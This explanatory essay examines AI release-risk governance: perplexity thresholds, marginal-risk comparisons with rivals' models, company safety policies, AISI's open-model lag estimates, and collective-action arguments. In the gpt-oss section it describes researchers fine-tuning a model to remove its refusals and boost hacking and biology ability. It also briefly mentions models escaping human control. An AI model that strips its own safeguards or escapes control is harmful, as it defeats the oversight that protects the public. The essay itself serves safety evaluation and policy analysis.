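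A more serious difficulty is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan gives the example of GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A rule based on perplexity alone would have treated those models as nearly equal.

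Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress such a rule would miss. Across 19 downloadable reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed perplexity limit (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov adjusted for differences in tokens, and the result was similar for code and ordinary web text.

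The estimate comes from a period without a limit. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably put more effort into later training, and progress could be faster than Ivanov estimated. Kaplan expects them to expand reinforcement learning and warns that this may be more dangerous. Companies might also find ways to raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise.

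A model's perplexity also doesn't show which abilities it has gained. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity values. Even if companies all measured perplexity the same way, they would have little basis for choosing a limit that a model would reach before it became dangerous.

Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, and argues that the most important comparison at first is between models in the same family. For that purpose, differences between companies don't matter. A developer could use a fall in perplexity to decide when a new model needs a full assessment, much as Anthropic used effective compute in 2025. It would need a separate rule for improvements after pretraining, such as Anthropic's six-month limit.

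## Comparing a model with rivals' models before release

A company can also compare its new AI model with models that other companies have already released. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, the new model may add little to what they can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to open-weight models, which anyone can download. It considers the added risk minimal if a model only offers abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is available.

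This argument concerns marginal risk, so it leaves open whether the total risk is acceptable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account in this way. They consider marginal risk a sensible concept in general, but find it unusual to measure it against competitors. An aviation company, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

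### What the argument assumes

Suppose company B wants to release a model because company A's is already on the market. B's release adds little risk only if the two models are similar, equally easy to get and equally well safeguarded, and if A can't withdraw its model.

Two models with the same score may have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two steps. Developer A's model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while developer B's model does the reverse. Both average 50%, and an attacker with only one of the models completes 9% of attacks. An attacker with both can use each model for the step it does well, and completes 81%. If A's model is already out, releasing B's therefore raises the success rate by 72 percentage points, even though the two models have the same average score.

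Attackers may also find one model much easier to use than another. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, and that switching from a company's online service to a model they have to run themselves can be difficult. If 1,000 people want to misuse AI but only 100 of them know about A's model and can run it, B could give the other 900 their first useful help by releasing its model in a popular app.

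B also has to know how good A's safeguards are. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testers can't identify all of them from a model's behaviour. Mistakes about safeguards can reinforce each other. If A and B each block 95% of dangerous requests, but each believes the other blocks only 80%, both may decide they can safely go down to 80%. Four times as many dangerous requests would then get through.

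If A runs its model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. B can't do either if it has released its model for download, and B's model could then become the main source of danger. A downloadable model is therefore a more stable baseline than one its developer still controls.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the argument covers only people who would deliberately misuse either model. Harm to ordinary users, such as harm from bad health advice, grows with the number of people who use a poorly safeguarded model. Each additional model that might escape human control also adds to the total risk. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

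### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic's policy permits comparisons with rivals under certain conditions. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from the whole industry. The company may decide that the industry-wide risk is high but go ahead partly because other developers' models would pose much of that risk anyway. Its Risk Report must then explain:

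- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The Trust is a separate body that can also request outside reviews. The policy doesn't define a "major" role, so the company has to judge when the extra approval is needed.

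An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
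| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The commitments to delay therefore don't apply to a model that could help make biological weapons but couldn't automate research. They also don't apply if Anthropic is level with several rivals and just one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to release may be strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but doesn't promise one.

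Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy started from stricter requirements. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic could lower them if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the original 2023 policy, this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency". The policy now starts from lower requirements for future models, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

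The April 2025 clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies if a rival releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then relax its own requirements only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

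These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they could still allow it to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous attempts and a rival's stop 90. OpenAI could drop to 91 and still be stricter than the rival, but nine times as many attempts would succeed against its model. Whether the overall risk would rise depends on how many of those attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model.

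When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This does not depend on the clause about relaxing safeguards, which is the only one that requires OpenAI to announce a change.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework supplements the 2025 one. *Path to Astra* shows that the company still applied the 2025 thresholds in September, although a new version was on the way.

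Meta built the comparison into the definition of its highest risk level. Under its February 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and rates it critical only if a specified threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can say that the other's model would have been enough for the scenario to occur, and neither model meets the definition.

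Meta updated that framework in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta’s Biggest AI Bet Yet* reports that Meta used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework for its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026. The 2025 wording may therefore no longer apply.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared its model with rivals' models before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become if someone retrained it for harm. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

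The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further in hacking and, with a web browser, in biology. They compared it with three downloadable models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that didn't refuse.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. It was generally the best of the downloadable models, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

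OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, so the comparison with o3 helped show that gpt-oss was below that level too. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach High in biology or hacking. The comparison with downloadable models addressed marginal risk. On most biology tests, another downloadable model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They say this finding contributed to the decision to release.

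The study is stronger than a test of the released version alone, because attackers can retrain a downloadable model. It also probably overstates the lead of gpt-oss, which errs on the side of caution, since the researchers didn't retrain the rival models or give them the same tools.

The evidence on marginal risk is mixed. On the troubleshooting test, one of four internal biology tests, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three downloadable rivals, even before the harmful training. Troubleshooting experiments may be where novices need help. The comparison with o3 also can't show that the release added little risk, because o3 had safeguards and OpenAI could withdraw it.

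A small lead also becomes part of the baseline for the next release, so gains can add up across companies, as they can across a single company's own models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes basing open-weight release decisions on comparisons with earlier releases as a "slippery slope."

### A lag measured in months

In July 2026 AISI estimated how long the best downloadable models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. It looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and compared the release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer cyber ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for downloadable models released between January and September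 2025.

Unlike a gap in points between two models on one test, a gap in months suggests how long a dangerous ability is likely to remain under companies' control. Defenders can use that time to fix their systems with the help of the strongest closed models. If they need six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a seven-month lag is long enough, but a four-month lag leaves them exposed for two months, even though the gap in points could be the same in both cases.

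Measuring gaps in months also makes different tests easier to compare, since five points may represent a year's progress on one benchmark and a week's on another. But the same number of months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

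The estimate applies only to hacking, and it is less precise than the dates make it look. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a gap between two models on 70 tasks could be as high as 6 points, so models with "similar" results might truly differ by more than ten points. AISI has even fewer cyber ranges and treats that comparison as weaker evidence. It also did no special elicitation for the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

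A short lag doesn't prove that a company's downloadable model would add little risk. The lag depends on when someone released a comparable model, and a company that releases one earlier leaves defenders less time to prepare. If rivals would reach the same level three months later, the release adds up to three months of danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same scores on AISI's hardest short hacking challenges. According to AISI, both are closed models that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in April 2026. If the usual lag had applied, downloadable models would have matched them between August and November. AISI warned against that conclusion because its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether downloadable models can repeat such large jumps.

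Of the two companies, only OpenAI sets a threshold for hacking ability in its rules. Williams and Freund note that hacking was never a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and that the February 2026 rewrite stopped listing it as an ability under active assessment. The same hacking score could therefore lead to a specific requirement at OpenAI but be left to the company's judgement at Anthropic.

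The close scores also wouldn't have been enough for either company to argue that its model added little risk given the other's, because the tests were too small to rule out a large difference between them. Under its own clause, OpenAI would also have needed to confirm that its rival's safeguards weren't comparable, and a hacking score doesn't measure safeguards.

Who can use each model matters as much as the scores. If one company gives its model only to vetted security teams, most criminals can't use it. A second company that offers an equally capable model to the public may then add almost as much risk as if the first model didn't exist, though strong safeguards would reduce that risk. Two companies could therefore reasonably make different release decisions about models with identical scores.

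### How total risk can climb

The main objection to comparing a model with rivals' models is that every company can point to the others while the total risk keeps growing. The essay *marginal risk is bs* imagines ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% a month. If the total starts at 100 and each increase builds on the last, it reaches about 110 after one month, 182 after six months and 330 after a year.

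The later increases also do more harm than the earlier ones, since one percent of 330 is 3.3 and one percent of 100 is only 1. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A fixed baseline would show this growth, as it does for a single company's releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers specify whether their baseline is a world without modern AI or the most dangerous models already available. Reporting both comparisons would show the small risk added by one release alongside the total added by all of them. But a single company can't limit that total if the others keep adding to it.

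Risk can also look small for each company when any one of them could cause the same disaster. In a deliberately extreme example, a commenter on *marginal risk is bs* supposes that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and 90% of the time its AI isn't safe enough to prevent a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then:

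| Number of developers | Probability of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, each can truthfully say that quitting alone would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points, even though the risk would fall from 89.3% to zero if all three quit. Under Meta's 2025 wording, none of the three AIs would clearly count as critical, because a catastrophe would still be likely if any one of them were removed.

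Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal disease. Some courts would hold every mine owner liable, even though each could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. An AI company that weakened its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones could face a similar liability claim, especially if it had already acknowledged the danger.

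### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic replies that a company can't solve this problem by holding back alone. If it paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company would also lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public with advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It thinks the recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers.

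Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they think dropping the promise to pause makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led governments or other companies to act. It wouldn't have the same effect if the company reported that the risk was unacceptable but continued anyway. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

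Other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reports. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could make whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for safety work, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. Neither of these would require Anthropic to fall far behind its rivals.

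In the commenter's example, one of three developers reduces the risk by 2.9 points if it quits, so Anthropic's argument for staying holds only if the developer's research and influence reduce the risk by more than that. This could be true, particularly if its safeguards become standard practice, but nobody has measured the effect. The argument is weaker for releasing a model than for continuing research, because a company can study a model and give defenders access to it without offering it to everyone.

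OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for coordination. It proposes to pace the most advanced development through collective action among companies and government measures that change their incentives. Such an agreement would weaken the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway, provided outsiders could check whether companies complied. For now, Anthropic largely assesses itself. Its policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need to assess the risk.
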